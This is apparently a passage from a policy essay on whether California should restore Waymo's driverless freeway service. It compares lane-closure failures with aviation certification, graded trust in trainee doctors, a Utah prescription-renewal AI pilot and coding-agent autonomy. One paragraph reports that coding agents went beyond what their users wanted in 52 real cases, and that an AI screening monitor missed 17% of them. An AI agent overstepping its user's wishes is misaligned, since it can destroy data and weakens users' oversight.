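Some of these dangers are easier than others for a company to avoid while it looks for a fix. Forecasts give some warning of floods, and school buses run on a timetable. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo declined and, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, did not say why. Agreeing would not have prevented every violation, because buses also stop on residential streets far from any school. Still, Waymo should have agreed until the violations stopped, since it would have lost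 only a few hours of service a day in a few places. Lane closures are much harder to avoid without keeping the cars off all freeways.

### Should regulators wait for an injury?

Waymo stressed that the closures on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries and, according to Potter, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The DMV acted because the cars had entered areas where workers, vehicles and equipment were present.

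The absence of injuries is weak evidence that Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes were harmless. The company's filings and the reports on them describe 24 entries in 2026: six in April, seven in May and 11 in the autumn. By the rule of three, 24 entries without an injury rule out only a risk above about one in eight per entry. If each entry had a 2% chance of seriously injuring someone, the chance of no serious injury in 24 entries would still be 62%. At the autumn's pace of about 100 entries a year, that risk would mean a serious injury about twice a year.

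Waymo could reply that the freeway service also prevents crashes. Suppose a tenth of the fleet's driving is on freeways, or about 19 million miles a year at its pace in the first half of 2026. Human drivers would have about four serious crashes over that distance at their rate on city streets, and probably fewer on freeways. On these rough assumptions, the freeway service might prevent as many serious injuries as it caused, or more.

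The argument is weaker than it looks because many passengers can still take a Waymo on city streets, where its record is excellent. They lose time and perhaps money. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change routes, trip lengths and the cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Some passengers will go back to human drivers, but a temporary ban preserves much of the safety benefit. It also removes a risk to road workers, who don't benefit from the rides.

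If a regulator acted on every near miss, companies would be less willing to report the many that nobody else sees, because each report could lose them a permit. California's old disengagement reports had a similar problem, because they made cautious companies look worse. A regulator can reduce this problem by investigating a first near miss, then restricting the cars if similar events recur after the company has said that it fixed the fault. It can also punish concealment more severely than the near miss itself, and collect reports from police and road crews, who see some of these events.

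Waymo's own practice supports acting early. The company restricted its whole fleet the same day an empty car drove into floodwater, without waiting for an injury or a second incident.

### Freeways or the whole service?

The Teamsters want California to revoke Waymo's licence altogether, citing a "growing list of red flags", according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. The union has an interest in keeping human drivers at work, but its argument deserves an answer because the same software drives the cars on freeways and city streets, and several of the recalls concern city streets.

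The recall over hand signals is the best example. On May 8, 2026, an officer waved a Waymo car to a stop at an intersection. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. The car seems to have stopped following the instruction once it lost sight of the officer, whereas a person would have remembered it. As in the freeway incidents, the car had to recognise that somebody had temporarily changed the normal rules. People can do this on both streets and freeways, but the cars may be poor at it in either setting.

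Even so, the DMV was right to leave the street permit in place. Waymo's crash record on city streets includes any collisions caused by its cars mishandling officers, buses and floods, and injury crashes there are still 82% less frequent than for human drivers. By Waymo's benchmark, people driving the fleet's 16 million miles a month would have about 50 more injury crashes a month than the fleet does. Waymo has published no comparable record for freeways, and a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph.

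The street record leaves out near misses. That can be a strong reason for a narrow restriction on city streets too, for example around schools at certain hours, but it doesn't justify stopping the whole service.

### When the regulator cannot trust the company

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. A California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

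The DMV's reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm also concluded that staff had not told officials about the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

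Cruise corrected the software within weeks but did not get its driverless permits back. If the only problem had been the car's decision to pull over with someone underneath it, the DMV could have judged the correction like any other. But a regulator learns about mileage, crashes and tests mainly from the company's reports. Once the regulator doubts those reports, it has less reason to trust the cars anywhere, including on streets where their record looks good.

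A regulator can adjust the rule of three for underreporting. Suppose a company reports only a share *r* of its failures, and reports none in *n* encounters with a hazard. The regulator can then rule out only failure rates above 3/(*rn*). If the company reports every failure, 3,000 encounters without a reported failure rule out rates above one in 1,000. If it reports half, the limit is one in 500. If the regulator has no idea what share the company reports, a clean record sets no limit.

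Cruise and Waymo also differed in the harm their cars had done, since the Cruise crash left a woman seriously injured. So the comparison can't show how much of Cruise's harsher penalty was due to what it told officials. But the DMV cited misrepresentation as a separate ground, and no software update could have fixed that. To regain the DMV's trust, Cruise would have had to give officials access to raw recordings and show that different people were deciding what to disclose.

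Waymo has not faced a similar charge over the freeway entries. It notified NHTSA of the three entries on November 9, and its filings describe its cars' mistakes in some detail. But a company can report events honestly and still be too optimistic about its own fixes. Waymo said its cars had become better than humans around school buses, but the violations continued. It returned to freeways after the June recall and expanded to Austin before the new entries came to light. In November, a spokesperson told Engadget that the latest recalls were "standard steps" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The DMV can reasonably believe Waymo's account of what its cars did and still insist on judging for itself whether they are ready to return.

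Passengers' trust is a separate matter. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) that people accept technology more readily when they understand its limits, and he thought companies would earn more trust by being open about them. That is good advice for a company that sells rides, but such openness would not protect a road worker.

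### What should count the second time

The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It has not published a pass mark or a timetable. It should require more evidence than it did in the summer, because the first fix presumably passed Waymo's tests before it failed on the road.

Suppose the DMV began by thinking that Waymo's tests were equally likely to catch 90% of bad fixes or only 30%, that any given fix had an even chance of working, and that a working fix would always pass. After the first fix passed, the DMV should have been 71% confident that it worked. The failure of that fix makes it much more likely that the tests catch only 30% of bad fixes. If a second fix passes the same tests, the DMV should be only 62% confident in it, even if it thinks the second fix was as likely to work, before testing,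 as the first.

Waymo therefore needs better tests as well as better software. It can check the new tests by running the summer's software through them, including reconstructions of all 11 autumn entries. If the old software passes, the tests cannot show that its replacement is any better. Waymo should also explain why the first fix failed, because without an explanation it has no good reason to expect the second fix to succeed.

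Road driving can provide some of the remaining evidence if the company counts closures instead of miles. Assume again that a tenth of Waymo's driving is on freeways, and that a car meets one lane closure every 1,000 miles. From October 1 to November 9, the fleet would have met about 2,100 closures and entered about one in 190. At a failure rate of one in 200, software that had not improved would have a 5% chance of passing 600 closures without entering any.

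A vehicle would have to drive about 600,000 miles in ordinary driving to encounter 600 closures. The DMV usually requires 25,000 miles before a light vehicle can add a new type of road, and a vehicle would encounter about 25 closures in that distance. Even if the fix did nothing, the vehicle would have an 88% chance of passing them all without an entry.

Closures are rare per mile, but road agencies plan many of them in advance, so Waymo could seek them out. If it sent test cars with specialists at the wheel to 50 different closures a night, it would reach 600 in 12 nights. The order restricts driverless operation, so it seems to allow such tests in California. Whenever a specialist steered the car away from a closed lane, Waymo would have to count a failure, unless a replay showed that the car would have stayed out on its own. The closures would also have to differ from one another, because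 cars that share software would otherwise only repeat the same test.

Such a test could expose a useless fix in under two weeks, but proving that a fix is good enough would take much longer. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 closures, or 60 nights. With one failure per 1,000 closures, a fleet driving 1.6 million freeway miles a month would still enter about 19 closed lanes a year. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 600 nights, so Waymo would need simulation and a second safeguard that still works when the car misreads the cones.

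California's new rules let local emergency officials send companies a temporary no-entry zone, which driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to the California DMV. Road agencies could send similar notices for lane closures. If cars misread one closure in 200 and the notices missed one in 20, independently of each other, a car would enter only one closed lane in 4,000. But a crew may set up early or in the wrong place, and notice of an unplanned closure after a crash may not arrive in time. Waymo's own attempts to steer its cars away from closures did not prevent the entries of November 9. Before giving Waymo credit for the notices, the DMV should therefore ask how many real closures they would have missed.

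If the evidence is good enough, the DMV could let the cars back in steps, perhaps first by day on a few freeways. Road agencies often close lanes at night, so the cars would avoid many closures by driving only during the day. The test cars would have to keep supplying evidence about night driving. The DMV could also announce in advance that any further entry into a closed lane would send the cars back to the previous step, so that it would not have to argue with the company about whether each incident was isolated.

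The DMV has authority only in California. The freeway pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was Waymo's own decision, so the company could restart driverless freeway rides in Arizona first and offer the results to California as evidence. Those results would help the DMV, but road workers in Phoenix would face the risk while California waited to see whether the second fix worked.

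## How do aviation, medicine and software agents grant autonomy in steps?

Aviation regulators let a machine do more when its measured failure rate is low enough for the next step, or when tests give them good reason to expect that it will be. Hospitals let a trainee doctor take on more work one task at a time, based on the judgement of people who have watched her work. Users of software agents mostly decide for themselves how much autonomy to grant. Regulators of driverless cars can learn the most from aviation, but some of its methods depend on cleared runways and on engines that fail independently of each other, and roads have nothing similar.

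### Landing in fog

Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, usually by following radio beams from the runway. How much of the landing the pilots may leave to the system depends on the runway visual range, the distance they can see along the runway. The table gives the usual lower limits for American operators, based on *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations for Takeoff, Landing, and Rollout* (2018) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation.

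| Category | Lowest visual range | Height by which pilots must see enough to continue |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1,800 feet | 200 feet |
| II | 1,200 feet, or 1,000 with better equipment | 100 feet |
| III, fail-passive system | 600 feet | 50 feet |
| III, fail-operational system | 300 feet | None |

The International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) *Manual of All-Weather Operations* (2024) defines fail-passive and fail-operational landing systems. If a fail-passive system fails, the aircraft stays steady on its path but will not land automatically. If part of a fail-operational system fails, the remaining parts can complete the landing. When pilots can see less, the landing must rely less on them taking over.

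The FAA compares permission for Category III landings, which are made in very low visibility, to a three-legged stool whose legs are the aircraft, the crew and the approach to the runway. The most limited of the three determines the minimum visibility for landing. A crew qualified to land with 300 feet of visibility still needs 600 if the runway's approach supports landings only at 600 or more.

An airline that has flown only Category I approaches and wants approval for Category III starts with 100 landings in Category I conditions or better. At least 90% must succeed, and FAA inspectors should watch at least ten. The airline then operates with a minimum runway visibility of 1,200 feet for six months and 600 or 700 feet for another six before the FAA lowers the minimum to 400 or 300 feet.

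Ten failures in 100 landings would rule out only failure rates above about 16%, so these landings can't show that dangerous failures are rare. That evidence has to come from certifying the aircraft's design. The trial mainly tests whether the airline can operate and maintain the equipment. The FAA can tolerate some failed approaches because the aircraft must be able to climb away safely from any point before touchdown.

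Automatic landings in clear weather are good evidence about landings in fog, because fog blocks the pilots' view but hardly affects the radio beams that guide the aircraft. Clear-weather driving is weaker evidence about how driverless cars will perform in fog, because fog affects their sensors.

A crew can lose permission to rely on automatic landing partway through an approach. If part of a fail-operational system fails above the aircraft's "alert height", which is 200 feet or lower, the crew must abandon the approach. Below that height, the remaining parts can finish the landing. New flight-control equipment requires a new demonstration, although an airline already experienced in Category III may need only 25 landings. Federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile also require new approval when the make, model or design of a Category II guidance component changes.

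### Flying farther on two engines

An aircraft with two engines can fly on one, but it has to reach an airport before the second fails. From 1953, American rules kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at their one-engine speed. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes how the limit rose to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. The FAA now allows more than 240 minutes on some remote routes.

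The regulator approves the aircraft's design and the airline separately. The design limits come from *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* in the Code of Federal Regulations. All rates below are in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The last column is a rough calculation from the design limit. It assumes that the engines fail independently and the aircraft is always at its greatest permitted distance from an airport.

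| Longest diversion | Highest rate for approving the design | Rate above which an airline must investigate | Loss of both engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 | Once in 100 million flight-hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | Once in 417 million |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | Once in 1.25 billion |

The calculated risk falls at each step even though the diversion gets longer. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the chance of losing both engines by three quarters, while doubling the diversion time only doubles that chance.

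Accidents are too rare to verify the last column by counting them, but single-engine shutdowns are common enough to count. Under the original method, the world fleet with a given airframe and engine must accumulate 250,000 engine-hours before approval. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that fleet would have about five shutdowns in that time. A design with twice that rate would have about a 7% chance of five or fewer.

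This calculation could be badly wrong if both engines can fail from the same cause. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, a 180-minute aircraft would lose both about once in 25 million flight-hours, nearly 17 times as often as in the table. The FAA therefore tells airlines to avoid doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit. If they can't avoid it, they need separate technicians or a second qualified person supervising, and they must confirm that the work succeeded before the aircraft flies far from an airport.

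Airlines must also build up their own experience. Under the standard process, an airline needs a year with the aircraft before it may fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and a year of those flights before it may fly up to 180 minutes away. To go beyond 240 minutes, it needs two years at 180 minutes or more, including one at 240. The experience required also depends on conditions along the route. In the Caribbean and western Atlantic, where airports are numerous and the weather is stable, an airline with little or no experience of the aircraft may fly up to 75 minutes from an airport.

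Most airlines no longer go through these steps one year at a time. According to the FAA, most later approvals came through an accelerated method, which requires the airline to demonstrate its procedures in advance. Manufacturers can also replace the 250,000 hours with tests. They must correct relevant faults from their earlier aircraft, run the engine through a long test and take it apart, and fly the longest permitted diversions on one engine. The Boeing 777 had 180-minute approval before it carried its first passengers in 1995. Engineers could justify this early approval because they understood a great deal about why engines fail.

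Airlines must report a shutdown within 96 hours. If their shutdown rate, averaged over 12 months, exceeds the limit, they have 30 days to investigate and report their findings to the FAA. The FAA does not withdraw permission for a high rate alone, which is sensible because one event can distort a small fleet's figures. Two twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 16,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown gives them a rate of 0.0625 per 1,000 engine-hours, above every limit in the table. If the airline's maintenance or operations are to blame, the FAA may shorten its permitted diversion time. If the design is to blame, the manufacturer must produce a plan to correct it.

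### Trusting a trainee with one task

Hospitals cannot observe a trainee doctor for 250,000 hours to count her failures. In *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training* (2005), the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed grading trainees by task instead. An "entrustable professional activity" is a piece of work, such as admitting a patient or handing one over at the end of a shift, that a supervisor can leave to a trainee who has shown she can do it.

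A medical trainee's grade for each task is the amount of supervision she needs. At the first of five levels, she may only watch. At the second she does the task with a supervisor in the room, at the third with one who can come quickly, and at the fourth unsupervised. At the fifth she may supervise others. She can be at the fourth level for admitting patients and the second for a lumbar puncture.

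A supervisor can decide how much to leave to a medical trainee during one shift, while a committee usually makes the lasting decisions. The committee draws on direct observation, tests, written work and discussions of her cases. In these discussions, an examiner can test her on conditions she has not yet met by asking what she would have done if the patient had been pregnant or had failing kidneys. Supervisors also consider whether she knows her limits and asks for help. Later guidance by ten Cate and colleagues suggests that her permission to do a task should lapse if she has not practised it for a set period.

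Supervisors' judgements are less precise than shutdown rates, but they can show differences between activities that a general licence does not. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, Schumacher, West and colleagues (2020) studied American trainees in paediatrics. Supervisors judged between 53% and 98% of them ready to work unsupervised by graduation, depending on the activity.

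### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. Politico reported that the pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The system was to pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could renew drugs in that class by itself. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy oversees the pilot under a programme that temporarily relaxes state rules, and the state can narrow the permission by ending that relief.

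Grading by drug class resembles ten Cate's grading by task, but 250 cases is a small sample. Even if the doctors found no serious errors, they could rule out only error rates above 1.2%. The reviews would also be least informative about the patients most at risk. Suppose one patient in 200 has developed a condition, such as kidney disease, that makes the usual drug dangerous. There is a 29% chance that none of the first 250 patients has it, in which case the reviews wouldn't show whether the AI can recognise it. Utah could add invented patients with such conditions, much as testers of driverless cars make dangerous events more common in simulation.

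Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is the company's best-known result, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an existing treatment has become unsafe. A plan that matches a doctor's can also still be wrong. It would be more useful to know how many renewals the reviewing doctors changed in each class, and why.

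John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned that AI poses serious risks to patients and doctors if doctors are not involved. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen said that AI should not renew prescriptions autonomously. Doctors' groups have an interest in keeping the work, but a renewal is also a chance to check whether the patient still needs the drug. Patients who can't get an appointment, however, may stop taking drugs they need, so a fair trial of autonomous renewal would count missed doses as well as bad renewals.

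### Letting a coding agent carry on

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Its user can approve each action individually or have all actions approved automatically. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that new users of its agent, Claude Code (those with fewer than 50 sessions), used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

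The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.) Anthropic suggests that they had changed how they supervised it, letting it run and stopping it when necessary instead of approving or refusing each action beforehand. On the most complex tasks, the agent paused to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

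This looks more like skilled supervision than growing neglect, but the study didn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who disliked it could stop using it. Because AI companies release new models every few months, some of a user's experience may be with a model she no longer uses.

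Asking users to approve each action may protect them less than it seems to. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and it worried that they would stop reading the requests. It had another AI model screen the actions instead. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the screening missed 17%. That is probably better than approving everything, but not good enough for an agent that can delete a company's only copy of its data.

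### Half the time, or four times in five

How long an agent can work unsupervised depends on how often its user can tolerate failure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

In late 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. At an 80% success rate, GPT's horizon was longer, at 32 minutes to Claude's 27. These differences between the models may be due to chance, since the plausible range for Claude's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20. But each model's horizon was at least four fifths shorter at 80% than at 50%. Newer models have longer horizons, but how long a task a user can rely on them to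 complete still depends on the success rate the user needs.

Even 80% reliability is far below what aviation requires. An engine at the design limit for 180-minute flights has a 99.998% chance of running for an hour without a shutdown. If the curves METR fitted to the two models held at 99% reliability, the models' horizons would be under a minute, though METR's tests contain too few tasks to measure reliability that high.

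A 50% success rate can be useful if failures have minor consequences and are easy to detect. If each attempt at a program has an independent 50% chance of success and automatic tests catch every faulty program, the agent needs two attempts on average. If half the faulty programs pass the tests, a third of the programs that the user accepts will be faulty.

AI companies also release some models in stages because of what the models do well. In April 2026, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing*, which gave a group of technology companies and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The group was to use it to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not plan a general release of the model and said it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous one. Anthropic set the stages by who could use the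 model, and it alone decided when to admit more users.

### What carries over to the road

The systems differ in how much they change between reviews, how soon people learn of failures and how well anyone can enforce the conditions of use.

| System | Changes between reviews | Discovery of failures | Enforcing the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engines and automatic landing | Few, and major ones need approval | Usually at once | Strong, through flight planning and airport control |
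| Trainee doctors | Gradual, usually for the better | Minutes to months | Good while a supervisor is nearby |
| Prescription AI | Possible with any software update | Often weeks or months | Easy for the list of drugs, hard for a patient's undisclosed illness |
| Coding agents | A new model every few months | At once if tests catch them, otherwise much later | Strong if the agent can reach only certain files and networks |
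| Driverless taxis | Frequent software updates | At once for crashes, uncertain for near misses | Strong for mapped roads and hours, weak for temporary closures |

The most useful idea from aviation is to limit the rate of a failure that happens often enough to measure, and to tighten that limit as the system is allowed to operate in more conditions. California requires the same test mileage for most permit changes. A regulator could instead set a maximum rate at which automated cars enter closed lanes, with a stricter limit for driving on every freeway at night than for driving on a few by day.

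An engine shutdown usually only forces an airliner to divert, because the other engine keeps running, but a driverless car that enters a closed lane has already put the road crew in danger. The regulator should therefore get most of its count from test cars with a specialist at the wheel who can take over if the car makes a mistake.

A second computer running the same software could not serve as the backup, because a backup must not fail for the same reasons as the main system. Closure notices from road agencies come closer to meeting that requirement.

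The three-legged stool also works well for driverless cars. The car, its support staff and the road could each have a limit, and the lowest would apply that day. If the remote staff were short-handed or a freeway's closure notices were unavailable, the company would have to restrict service even though the car had not changed. The FAA's rule that airlines confirm a repair before a long flight also supports testing software fixes at real lane closures before passengers return.

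Airports can control conditions in ways that cities can't. The *Manual of All-Weather Operations* describes areas around the landing antennas that vehicles must stay out of during instrument landings. Nobody can clear a freeway of debris, police and road crews before each driverless trip. A car also can't climb away from a hazard as an aircraft can, and stopping in a traffic lane may create another hazard.

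Medicine's task-by-task grading suits machines even better than people, because a machine's skills are more uneven. Examiners can use simulation to test how a car would handle hypothetical situations, much as they ask a trainee "what if" questions. But a trainee may work with a supervisor nearby rather than in the room only if she knows when to call for help, and a car that fails to detect traffic cones will not request help with them.

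Of the three fields, software agents are the weakest model for self-driving cars. A programmer can often undo an agent's mistake, and the files at risk are usually her own or her employer's, so she can reasonably let it do more as she gets used to it. But a passenger who has grown comfortable riding on freeways has no right to accept risk on behalf of the people repairing them.
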